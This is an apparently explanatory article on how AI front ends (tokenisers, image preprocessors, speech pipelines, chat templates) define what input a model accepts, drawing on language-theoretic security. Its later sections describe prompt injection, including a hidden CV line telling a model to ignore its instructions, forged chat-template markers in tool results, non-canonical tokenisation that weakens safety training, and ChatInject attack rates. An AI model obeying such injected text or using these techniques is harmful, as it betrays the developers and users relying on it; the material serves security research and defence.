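# Input boundaries in the tokenisers, image preprocessors and speech front ends of deployed AI models

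## What does it mean for an AI model to accept an input?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes with numbers, so software called the front end must first convert the sentences, photographs and voice recordings that people send it. The front end is a tokeniser for text, an image preprocessor for pictures, and a chain of programs that captures sound and extracts measurements from it for speech. The model processes whatever the front end passes on, and in this setting an input is accepted if it gets through the front end. An input can be accepted even if the sender didn't mean to send it or the designers didn't want it to get through, and security faults appear where developers assume otherwise.

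### From sender to model

When a customer types a question into a chatbot, the browser sends it as a string of bytes. Software decodes the bytes into characters using Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol. The tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, numbered pieces that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model receives only a list of the token numbers, without the font, colour or layout on the customer's screen.

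If she sends a photograph of the bill instead, more is lost. The phone stores a compressed file, which the front end decodes into a grid of pixels, shrinks if it is too large, and cuts into small squares called patches. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the sizes. On its standard tier, a picture of 2000 by 1500 pixels shrinks to 1269 by 952, about two fifths of the original pixel count. The front end then pads the right and bottom edges to the next multiple of 28 pixels and counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 1,564 tokens. On the high-resolution tier, the same file keeps its full size and uses 3,888 tokens. Two models from the same company can therefore process different pictures from the same file. Anthropic advises developers to resize images before sending them, so that the model processes the same picture they have. Other companies cut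 images differently. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 patches.

A spoken request starts as a pressure wave in the air. The microphone and its converter measure the pressure thousands of times a second, and each measurement is a sample. Software groups the samples into frames, which are short overlapping stretches of a few hundredths of a second, and usually describes each frame by how much energy it has at different pitches. Some systems then turn the frames into a written transcript and pass it to the language model as ordinary text tokens, which removes most of the tone of voice and background noise. Others turn the frames into audio tokens that the model takes in directly, which keeps some of the noise.

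### The input as a language

Security researchers had a theory of input boundaries well before chatbots. In December 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* to treat the valid inputs of any program as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings. They proposed to treat the code that handles input as a machine for recognising that language. This approach is called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In LangSec, a recogniser is any procedure that decides whether an input is valid and what it is.

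Most programmers write a recogniser without planning to. They put a length check in one place, a search for a forbidden character in another and an error handler somewhere further in, and together these determine which inputs get through. According to the LangSec school's website, this "de facto recognizer" fails to match what the programmers assumed about their data. The inputs that get through form the program's accepted set, even if nobody has ever written that set down.

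Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021), in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, distinguish three easily confused sets: all possible inputs, the inputs the designers regard as correct, and the inputs the code handles safely. One of their cases is a picture that disabled Android phones in the summer of 2020. When an owner set it as wallpaper, the phone converted its colours to another colour standard, a single pixel overflowed the permitted range, and the phone restarted, loaded the wallpaper and restarted again. A check against the official file format would have let the picture through, because it was a valid image that the conversion step could not handle.

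LangSec's remedy is full recognition before processing. The designers write a grammar of valid input and keep it as simple as they can. A dedicated parser, the program that works out an input's structure, checks the whole input against the grammar, and the rest of the software uses none of it until the check succeeds. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, gives a practical reason for this order. A program that checks input while processing it, a habit the paper calls shotgun parsing, may find an error halfway through, after it has acted on the first half, which leaves its internal state hard to predict.

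Formal languages are ranked by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. A fixed-length format needs only a machine with a finite number of states. Data with nested brackets, such as JSON, needs a machine with a stack, which keeps track of the brackets still open. In the most powerful rank, an input can amount to a program, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether it is valid. Sassaman and colleagues concluded that a system whose valid inputs cannot be simply parsed "cannot in practice be made secure".

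Some evidence for the benefit of full recognition comes from OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Of the 47 vulnerabilities reported in it between January 2015 and June 2016, Momot and colleagues judged that 35 would not have occurred if its design had avoided the errors in their catalogue, and they attributed 13 to shotgun parsing in particular. They advocate the method, though, and were judging one library in hindsight, without counting the cost of building OpenSSL that way. Ali and colleagues admit that few developers had adopted the approach by 2021. Still, it is striking that a cryptographic library failed mostly at reading its input and only occasionally at cryptography.

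The school's other demand is that programs that work together read the same input the same way. When they interpret the same bytes differently, this is called a parser differential. In *PKI Layer Cake*, Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009) found a clear case in the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. An authority checks the applicant's right to a site name and then signs the certificate. Suppose the applicant lists his own domain first, then a bank's, and finally a wildcard that stands for every site. OpenSSL returned only the first name, so an authority that relied on it would find the request harmless. Internet Explorer accepted every name in the list, including the bank's. Firefox took only the last name, the wildcard, and would therefore have accepted the certificate for any site.

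None of the three programs had to crash for this to work, and an engineer who tested any one of them alone could easily have missed it, which is why it is useful to compare them. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) formalised the comparison as an attack technique: give one input to two implementations, compare the structures they build, and treat every difference as a possible vulnerability. For sufficiently complex languages, there is no general procedure for proving that two parsers agree, which is one more reason the school wants input formats kept simple. Engineers have long disagreed about whether a program should tolerate malformed input at all.

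### What changes when the recogniser is learned

A message to a chatbot has no specification, whereas a certificate has one, even if a bad one. The message may be misspelt, half in Polish, or a page of error logs pasted in by mistake, and the tokeniser will still turn it into a list of numbers from which the model will produce an answer. No one has written a grammar of the messages a general assistant should receive, and it is hard to imagine what one would look like.

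Front ends reject some inputs. OpenAI accepts four types of image file and rejects a picture that still exceeds 30,000 patches after resizing. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic rejected images larger than 8000 by 8000 pixels. But these limits apply to format and size, and a picture of any content can satisfy them. A deployed model therefore accepts almost anything that fits. The model can decline a request in its reply, but only after it has processed the input, and LangSec set out to end the practice of processing input before rejecting it.

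The other change is that instructions and data arrive in the same input. Databases faced a similar problem with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers prevent it by fixing the command in advance and passing the user's text separately as a parameter, so the database engine cannot execute it. David C explains why this does not work for language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and the developer's instructions and a stranger's document are both just tokens. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also contrasts conventional software, which keeps trusted commands apart from untrusted input, with models that process both in one context. According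 to *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), this blurring is deliberate, since flexible reasoning depends on it. Developers do put special tokens around the parts of a conversation to mark who is speaking, but how the model treats those tokens depends on its training, and no rule outside the model enforces them.

Prompt injection is text placed in data so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score each applicant's CV. One applicant hides a sentence in the file telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview, and the model does so. David C defines the term as a developer's mistake of joining their own instructions to untrusted content and then trusting the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. Both definitions describe the same event, but his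 has the advantage of identifying the developer, who can do something about it.

By the standard of 2011, a model that reads free text cannot be secured. David C reaches nearly the same conclusion by different reasoning. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Some in the LangSec school are more hopeful. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, a report for the school's 2025 workshop, von Hippel and Miyazono want to apply the method where a grammar is available, namely to the structured data that models output and the calls they make to outside tools. A company that routes requests to models told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured output and about 33% involved tool calls. At the May 2026 workshop (abstracts in LangSec 2026), Hugo O'Connor presented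 a language for messages between AI agents. Its grammar stays within the class for which a computer can check whether two grammars are equivalent, and some of its safety properties have machine-checked proofs.

Both proposals improve safety by restricting the language a program accepts. This is sound when programs exchange data with each other, and a strict check on tool calls limits the damage whatever text the model received earlier. But it provides no grammar for a CV or a customer's email, and language models are useful largely because they accept such text in whatever form it arrives.

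### Four readings of one input

The intended input is what the sender meant to convey, which in the recruiter's case was a CV and an order to the model. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV because the sentence containing the order is invisible on the page. The model receives the tokens of the whole file, including that sentence, joined to the employer's instructions.

Many deployments add a filter that inspects the input before the model receives it. In *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, every request first passes through a proxy named Guard, which detects the language of the text and routes it to the checks for that language. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) uses a small separate model as the guard. This model writes an assessment of the query in ordinary words, and a fixed pattern-matching step then extracts a label of safe, unsafe or controversial. Either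 kind of filter has its own front end, which may extract text from a file differently from the main model's front end or cut off a long document at a different point. If it does, the filter's result applies to an input that the model never received.

A filter can also be too simple to parse the input it screens. Sassaman and colleagues noted that web developers used to screen database input with simple search patterns, which cannot track the nested structure common in the database language. David C warns against the equivalent for language models, a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways and the model will still interpret it correctly.

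A boundary mismatch occurs when the sender, a human observer, a filter or the model interprets differently what the input is, or where it begins and ends. When both parties are programs, the mismatch is called a parser differential. Mismatches between people and programs also predate language models. Ali and colleagues describe a 2020 attack on digitally signed PDF files in which one person signs the page shown on screen, the attacker makes a change that the format permits, and the next person to open the file sees different content under a signature that the software still reports as valid. For AI systems, von Hippel and Miyazono give the example of invisible Unicode characters in the configuration files of coding assistants, which the model processes but a developer reviewing the file cannot see.

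Many mismatches involve no attacker. If resizing blurs the last digit on the photographed bill, the customer can still read the total on her phone, but the model receives only the blurred digit and may answer wrongly. A mismatch becomes a security fault when someone can choose an input that the model will misread in his favour, and the system then acts on the misreading. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can trick into using them on his behalf. If the model only writes summaries, an injected sentence spoils a summary, but if it can also send email and search the personnel records, the applicant has in effect gained both powers.

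For this reason David C puts more weight on limiting what the system can do than on keeping hostile text out. He recommends that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule doesn't prevent the misreading, but an attacker gains much less from it. To apply it, the developer must record outside the model which party supplied each part of the input, because the model receives a single sequence of tokens.

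## How does a tokeniser turn text into tokens, and can one text have several readings?

Most current language models split text by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which was introduced in 1994 as a data compression method. Developers build the tokeniser before they train the model. A program takes a sample of text, split into bytes, and finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. It merges that pair into a new piece, adds the piece to the vocabulary and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The vocabulary and the list of merges, kept in the order learned, then stay fixed, and the tokeniser applies them to every text it receives.

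### From text to tokens

Some tokenisers first normalise the text, rewriting different encodings of the same text into one standard form. For example, Unicode can represent é as a single number for the whole letter or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. Without normalisation, the two versions produce different tokens even though they look the same.

Next, the tokeniser splits the text into chunks that are roughly words. It merges only within each chunk, so no token can span two chunks (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, 2025). It usually cuts just before a space, so the space belongs to the word that follows, and "cat" at the start of a text is a different token from "cat" in the middle of a sentence. Rules for digits and punctuation vary. The tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3.1 cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left.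 *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1000000, which becomes 100, 000 and 0.

Within each chunk, the tokeniser starts from the smallest pieces and works through the merge list from the top, joining every pair that matches. The result does not depend on the list alone. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) formally defines two common implementations, SentencePiece and the Hugging Face library, and examines how they relate for differently constructed merge lists. Reserved tokens, such as the one that opens a speaker's turn, skip this process because the software matches them before merging starts. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that the characters that spell a reserved token can also reach the model as ordinary tokens.

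The smallest pieces are usually bytes. Nearly all web text is stored in UTF-8, which encodes each character as one to four bytes. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a letter of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, three. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) sorts tokenisers into two families by how they use these bytes. A byte-level tokeniser may merge bytes in any way, even into a token that holds only part of a character. OpenAI has used this kind since GPT-2, and Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models use it too. A byte-fallback tokeniser builds its tokens from whole characters, but also has a token for each single byte, which it uses for characters missing from its vocabulary. The first three generations of Gemma, Google's open models, work this way. Firestone and colleagues tested Gemma 3 on a many-eyed letter O that occurs in a single fifteenth-century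 manuscript, and the tokeniser split it into three single-byte tokens.

Both kinds accept every string, because any text is a sequence of bytes and the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible byte values. If no merge applies, the tokeniser returns one token per byte. In LangSec's terms, it is a recogniser that accepts every input, so any validation an application needs has to happen elsewhere.

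The guarantee fails if the vocabulary lacks some of the byte values. *TokEval* (2026), which presents a suite for evaluating tokenisers, trained three of its own on English text. They cannot represent every byte because the training program added only the byte values that appeared in its sample. *TokEval* also reports that the Hugging Face library leaves byte fallback off by default.

The tokeniser of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has no token for one of the bytes that UTF-8 can use. Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the tokeniser replaces this byte with the reserved token that marks the end of a text. Ordinary text never triggers the substitution, because Unicode has not yet assigned any character whose encoding contains the byte. It is still an odd choice, because it turns a byte of the input text into a structural marker.

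### Six ways to write "lower"

Suppose a toy tokeniser has learned three merges in this order: l+o, lo+w, e+r. Given the word "lower", it starts from the letters l, o, w, e, r. The first merge produces lo, w, e, r, the second produces low, e, r, and the third produces low, er. No more merges apply, so the model receives two tokens.

This tokeniser's vocabulary has eight entries: the five letters of "lower", plus "lo", "low" and "er". Merging keeps the shorter pieces, so the word can be split into tokens in several ways. Its first three letters can appear as "low", as "lo" and "w", or as "l", "o" and "w". Its last two can appear as "er", or as "e" and "r". This gives six possible sequences, all of which join up to form "lower". The tokeniser produces only one of them, "low" and "er", which is called the canonical tokenisation. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length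 of the text.

To check whether a sequence is canonical, a program can join its tokens into text, run the tokeniser on that text and compare the result with the original sequence. For BPE, Hayase and colleagues prove that a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical on its own, so a program can check the pairs instead. The sequence lo, w, er fails at its first pair, because the tokeniser would have merged lo and w.

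The order of the merges also affects how a word is split. If the program had learned w+e before the other three, "lower" would come out as lo, we, r, and the model would never receive the "er" that English speakers recognise as an ending. The merges are based on counts, not meaning, so tokens may not match the meaningful parts of a word. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the German word Eigelb (egg yolk), which is made of Ei (egg) and gelb (yellow). One tokeniser splits it into E, igel (Igel is German for hedgehog) and b.

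A customer who types into a chatbot can't choose the tokens, because the provider's tokeniser turns the text into its canonical sequence. Non-canonical sequences reach models in other ways. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can feed it any list of token numbers. Developers who prune or replace a vocabulary after training change how the same text splits. Software that tokenises two pieces of text separately and then joins the results can also create a non-canonical sequence by accident. For example, the toy tokeniser turns "lo" into lo and "wer" into w, er. Joining them gives lo, w, er, one of the five non-canonical spellings of "lower". A later section covers what happens when components in a system re-tokenise each other's text.

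### How models handle the other spellings

A model receives the six tokenisations of "lower" as six different lists of numbers, and nothing in the numbers shows that they represent the same word. Training uses the canonical tokenisation almost exclusively, so one would expect a model to fail badly on the other five.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on three instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to answer requests. They took 20 benchmarks, mostly in English, and randomly split the tokens of each question into smaller valid tokens, leaving the text unchanged. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When the researchers split everything into single characters, the figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Losses on some benchmarks were much larger than the average. Qwen dropped from 72.4% to 55.6% on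 a set of puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, and OLMo lost about half of its score on a set of school science questions.

On some tasks, Llama did better with a different tokenisation from the canonical one it was trained on. Splitting text into characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Grouping digits from the right, as people do when they write large numbers, raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

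The tolerance comes from instruction tuning, a late stage of training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, produced gibberish when Zheng and colleagues split the prompt into characters. Asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear". The answer is misspelt but responds to the request, so the model had evidently understood it. The researchers suggest that both base and instruction-tuned models process the odd tokens as though the text contained spelling mistakes. A base model continues in the same misspelt style. Instruction tuning puts the request and the answer in separate turns of a conversation, so the model learns to answer fluently however the request is written. When the researchers varied the training procedure, they found that this separation of turns was the important factor.

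Re-segmentation reduces performance more in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. With random re-segmentation, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Llama lost 41% when the text was split into characters. Zheng and colleagues had measured a loss of 12.3% for the same Llama model, but this is not strictly comparable with the 23.7%, because the tasks differ and Ghosh and Jyothi drew at random from all possible segmentations. Within Ghosh and Jyothi's data, performance fell less in English than in languages such as German, French and Portuguese, and it fell more in languages that the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. They left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the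 main comparison because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost letter by letter, so the averages omit some of the languages that tokenisers serve worst.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that random segmentation cut accuracy by 29.8% in a small Llama model trained only on canonical sequences. Training on randomly chosen segmentations made models more robust without reducing their accuracy on canonical text or making them slower to run. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on varied segmentations of English alone also improved robustness in other languages.

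Average benchmark scores are the wrong measure of security, because safety training carries over to non-canonical sequences less well than meaning does, as Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck found in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025). Baser, Nawal and colleagues report a similar gap in *The Tokens Remember* (2026) for facts that developers have tried to edit or delete from a model. Users cannot choose the segmentation if a hosted service accepts only text and tokenises it itself. The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce that restriction once people have downloaded the model, so training on varied segmentations is the more promising defence there.

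### Prompts that end inside a token

A language model continues a text by predicting the next token, so it works best when the prompt ends where a token ends, but people do not know where that is. Xu and colleagues call the resulting fault the partial-token problem. They illustrate it by giving a small Llama 3.2 model the prompt "natural language processin". Any reader would add a "g", but the model gives that letter a probability of 0.002.

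The cause is the canonical tokenisation, which always gave the model "processing" as a single token in training. The unfinished word reaches the model as two tokens, "process" and "in". In training, g practically never followed those two tokens, because the tokeniser would have merged the whole word, so the model correctly learned that g is very unlikely there. Xu and colleagues found that the whole phrase was about 30 million times more probable under its canonical tokens than when g arrives separately. Hayase and colleagues give a milder case, in which a user types "Hello wor" and OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. If the prompt is only "Hello", the model gives "world" a probability of 0.03, so typing the first three letters of the word makes the model about sixty times less likely to complete it.

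In English, users can mostly avoid the trouble by ending a prompt with a complete word and no trailing space, since the tokeniser would have attached that space to the next word. *SuperBPE* (2025) explains that complete words are safer because no token can straddle the boundary between the prompt and its continuation if the splitting step separates them. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes the difficulty as a tension between users, who write characters, and engineers, who build models over tokens. It gives the example of prompting GPT-2 with "In the kingdom of the blind, the", where an extra space at the end leaves the prompt reading the same to a person but gives the model a different problem.

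Chinese has no spaces between words, German runs words together, and code piles up punctuation. Xu and colleagues measured how often a boundary between words, or the right-hand edge of a punctuation mark in code, falls in the middle of a token:

| Tokeniser | Chinese | German | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4% | 4.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
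| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 25.1% |

They then asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off at one of these places. Accuracy was 60 to 95% lower than when the prompt was cut at a token boundary. Given the Chinese for "it is", Qwen3-32B left out the "a" that should have followed, because "is a" is a single token in its vocabulary. Larger models were no better and often worse, perhaps because they have learned the tokeniser's patterns more thoroughly.

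These prompts were chosen to trigger the fault, so the figures show how severe it is when it occurs but give little indication of how often users encounter it. Users should rarely encounter it in ordinary chat, because the chat template puts reserved tokens between the user's message and the reply, and the model starts a new text instead of finishing the user's word. The fault mainly affects tools that continue what somebody is typing, especially code editors, and software that forces a model's output into a fixed format.

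The simplest remedy is token healing, which removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model generate again from there, using only tokens consistent with the removed text. The toy tokeniser splits the prompt "lowe" into low and e. Healing removes the e, and the model can then generate er. Removing one token is not always enough. In the "processin" example it would leave "process", and the model has learned that "process" followed by "ing" does not occur either. Some variants therefore remove more than one token. Token healing gave mixed results in Xu and colleagues' tests.

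Exact methods convert the model's probabilities for tokens into probabilities for characters. They take every canonical token sequence whose text begins with the prompt and add up the probabilities by the character that comes next. Suppose, for example, that after the token low the toy model gives er a probability of 0.3 and e a probability of 0.1. The next character is then e with probability 0.4, and the next two characters are er with probability 0.3. The probability of r after "lowe" is therefore 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 75%. Given the tokens low, e as input, the model would have put the probability of r close to zero.

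Counting every token sequence that covers a prompt, canonical or not, takes exponential time. Hayase and colleagues estimate that it would mean processing about 10³⁰ tokens for prompts that ordinarily take 24. Their method, ByteSampler, keeps only the canonical sequences. These differ from one another only near the end of the prompt, because BPE's choice of each token depends on only a limited stretch of the text after it. As a result, the method processes an average of just 0.72 extra tokens per prompt. Xu and colleagues found that it brought accuracy on the repetition task to 100%. It is exact only if the model puts no probability on non-canonical sequences, which is nearly but not entirely true. Still, the case for code completion providers to use it seems strong. Developers can also drop merges at random during training so that the model learns what its tokens are made of.

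### Tokens the model barely learned

The tokeniser and the model learn from different data, at different times. A string that is common in the tokeniser's sample gets its own token, but if the string hardly occurs in the model's training data, the model never learns to use that token. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found such tokens in OpenAI's models, the best known of which is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. People call these glitch tokens because a model that receives one may respond with something unrelated, deny that the word is there or repeat itself.

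Land and Bartolo found a way to identify under-trained tokens without testing every token. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and training adjusts it when the token comes up. Embeddings that are never adjusted stay close to their starting values, shrink towards zero, or end up resembling those of tokens known to be unused. Land and Bartolo ranked each vocabulary by these signs and prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary's tokens were confirmed as under-trained. The counts ranged from 6 tokens in Jamba, a model from AI21, to 3,161 in the smallest Gemma model.

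The strings often come from a single unusual document. Because StarCoder2's developers published their data, Land and Bartolo could trace several long tokens to a Java file that demonstrates the maximum length of a variable name, and Swiss German dialect words in the vocabulary to a file of solutions to a word game. Models tend to have more of these tokens when their developers borrow a tokeniser and train the model on different data. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokeniser and the model on the same collection, has very few.

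Merging also creates under-trained tokens. Once the toy tokeniser has learned "low", the token "lo" remains in the vocabulary. If "w" follows every "lo" in the training data, the model never receives the token "lo" during training, though a user may later type it. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of three models for code, found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens. In the other two models, CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most under-trained tokens were words or characters outside the Latin alphabet. The study proposes preventing a few large code repositories from dominating the tokeniser's sample.

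*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger audit, tested every entry in the vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Each model was asked to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and a token that failed any of the three tests counted as a glitch. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary failed. These rates are about twenty times those Land and Bartolo reported in 2024, but the two audits measured different things. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that rarely appeared in a model's training data, whereas a model can miscount the letters of a word it knows well, because it receives the word as one number. Tokens that failed only the counting test make up 15 to 29% of the glitches in *GlitchPatch*. The results also partly reflect how good the model is, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 22,026 glitch tokens and the 70-billion-parameter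 version, with the same vocabulary, has 15,878.

The effects still show up in practice. When Tang and colleagues asked one model about "fort awesome", it described an icon library, but it described a fort-building game when they wrote "fortawesome", which is a single token and the library's name in code. They also cite user reports of glitch behaviour in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, though a forum post is weak evidence for the cause of a failure. The most interesting case for input boundaries is an older one, in which Land and Bartolo found a Chinese character that appeared to make models of the GPT-4o family produce the end-of-text token, so a single character of ordinary content could end the reply.

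A developer might try to repair a glitch token by deleting the merge that produces it, so that the model receives its parts instead. Tang and colleagues tried this on two models. It fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens, but it broke so many working tokens that the total number of glitch tokens rose. In Qwen3.8, for example, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser also needs it to build "Infrastructure", which works until that merge is deleted.

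Their own method does not change the tokeniser. For each glitch token, they search for another token sequence that produces the same text, test it on the model and store it in a table. At run time, the software swaps the glitch token for its replacement. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average and cannot affect inputs that contain none. However, some tokens have no alternative sequence, and the developer has to rebuild the table whenever the model changes, which took up to about two hours on eight graphics processors. The method makes good use of the tolerance that Zheng and colleagues discovered, since it deliberately gives the model a non-canonical sequence.

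Preventing under-trained tokens takes less work than dealing with them later. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a tokeniser for Indian languages that fills the last tenth of its vocabulary with phrases of several words instead of ever rarer fragments. A small model trained with it had far fewer under-trained tokens than one with a standard tokeniser of similar size. However, tokens that span several words cause the partial-token problem even when a prompt ends in a complete word. Land and Bartolo advise developers to process text identically for the tokeniser, the training and the finished product, and to look for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), a position paper, calls more broadly for auditing tokenisers, tracking their versions and including them in security tests.

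### Bytes that do not form characters

A byte-level tokeniser can represent any sequence of bytes, including sequences that are not valid text. UTF-8 restricts which byte may follow which, and 13 of the 256 byte values never occur in it. A sequence that breaks these rules is ill-formed. Ill-formed sequences seldom matter in input, because most services decode a message into characters before passing it to the tokeniser. They can appear in output because the model chooses tokens one at a time, and a token may hold only the first part of a character. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with such a token can produce ill-formed output. This includes the vocabularies of byte-fallback tokenisers, since most of their reserve bytes are not valid characters on their own.

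Software that finds an ill-formed byte sequence can stop with an error, drop the invalid bytes or put a replacement character in their place, usually a question mark in a black diamond. Serving software, which runs a model and sends its answers to users, generally inserts the replacement character. This caused problems when the software began to stream answers, showing each token as it arrived. If a three-byte Hindi letter is split across two tokens, each token is ill-formed on its own and becomes a replacement character, although the two together would form a valid letter.

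A user reported the fault in Hugging Face's serving software in 2023, and Firestone and colleagues found the same problem in three other widely used programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang. The usual fix is to hold tokens back until they complete a character. Cyrillic text may never show the problem if its letters are not split between tokens, so a developer who tests only in English or Russian could easily miss it.

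The same assumption broke programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar. One of them, SynCode, checked whole characters and crashed on all 100 test cases that required an emoji as the answer. After its developers rewrote it to check bytes, it stopped crashing, and the model gave the right emoji in 62 cases.

Silently dropping invalid bytes is the most dangerous way to handle them, and the Unicode standard strongly discourages it. Dropping them joins the text on either side, which can create a meaning that neither part had. If a filter inspects the text before the bytes are dropped, it may approve two harmless fragments that the next program receives as one forbidden word.

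## Can a user write the markers that separate one speaker from another?

Users can write these markers in most open-weight models. The markers are strings of ordinary characters, developers publish them with the model, and common software converts them into the same reserved tokens whether they come from the chat template or an untrusted web page. It is less clear how much an attacker gains from the reserved tokens themselves, as two studies measured this in September 2026 and got very different results.

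### How a chat template marks the speakers

A language model continues a single sequence of tokens, so software has to write the whole conversation as one text, following a fixed pattern called the chat template. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the template of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each turn opens with a start marker and a word for the role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the customer, assistant for the model, and tool for results from other software. The message follows, and an end marker closes the turn. To get a reply, the software opens an assistant turn and leaves it unfinished, and the model continues it until it produces the end marker.

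Agents need more markers. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a web search or a payment system, to carry out a task for the user. Qwen's template has separate pairs of markers for the list of available tools, each tool call, each result, and the reasoning the model writes before it acts. When an agent opens a web page, the page's text appears between the markers for a tool result.

The tokeniser looks these strings up in a table. In Qwen3, the table turns the twelve-character start marker into a single token. Without the table, as Zhan and colleagues point out, merging would turn the same characters into six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to identical text.

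The fault arises because the software usually writes out the whole conversation, template and messages together, before tokenising it. Nothing then distinguishes a marker that the template added from one that was already in a message. For example, an agent might summarise a supplier's email that contains an end marker, then a start marker with the word "system", then an order to forward the company's invoices. The forged markers become the same tokens as real ones, so the model receives a tool result that stops halfway through the email, followed by what appears to be a new instruction from the developer. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, trace the fault to using the same function to tokenise the template, which must be able to produce reserved tokens, and message content, which must not.

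Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM, a common program for serving models, passes on markers in user messages and tool results as reserved tokens, but some hosted services reject any text that contains them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes other systems, in which a typed start marker becomes several ordinary tokens. Even in those systems, the model often treats a tool result containing the fake marker as if it came from the user, especially if the text reads like a normal request.

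Developers have known about the problem for years. According to Robust Intelligence's *prompt injection attack on gpt 4*, OpenAI warned when it released its ChatML template that users could forge reserved tokens by typing them into a prompt built as plain text. Carlini, in *little bobby endoftext*, describes a chatbot bug involving the marker for the end of a document. He guesses that chat training had introduced a different marker for the end of a conversation, and that the code that stops the model's reply checked only for the new one. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that tokenisers should not look for reserved tokens in their input, because doing so at worst creates a vulnerability equivalent to SQL injection.

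### What a forged turn gains

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, measured how much a forged turn helps an attacker who controls only the result of one tool. They wrapped ordinary prompt injections in the target model's own template, so that the attacker's instruction appeared to come from the user. This raised the average attack success rate across six open-weight models from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool.

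The gain depended on the template. GLM-4.5, whose template marks roles clearly, followed none of the plain injections on InjecAgent but 57.3% of the wrapped ones, and 72.2% when the attacker also imitated its markers for tool calls. Grok-2's template has only a light separator between turns, and its rate on the same benchmark rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. The attacks also disrupted users' tasks. Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of them on AgentDojo when the injection was plain text and 35.0% when it had a forged template.

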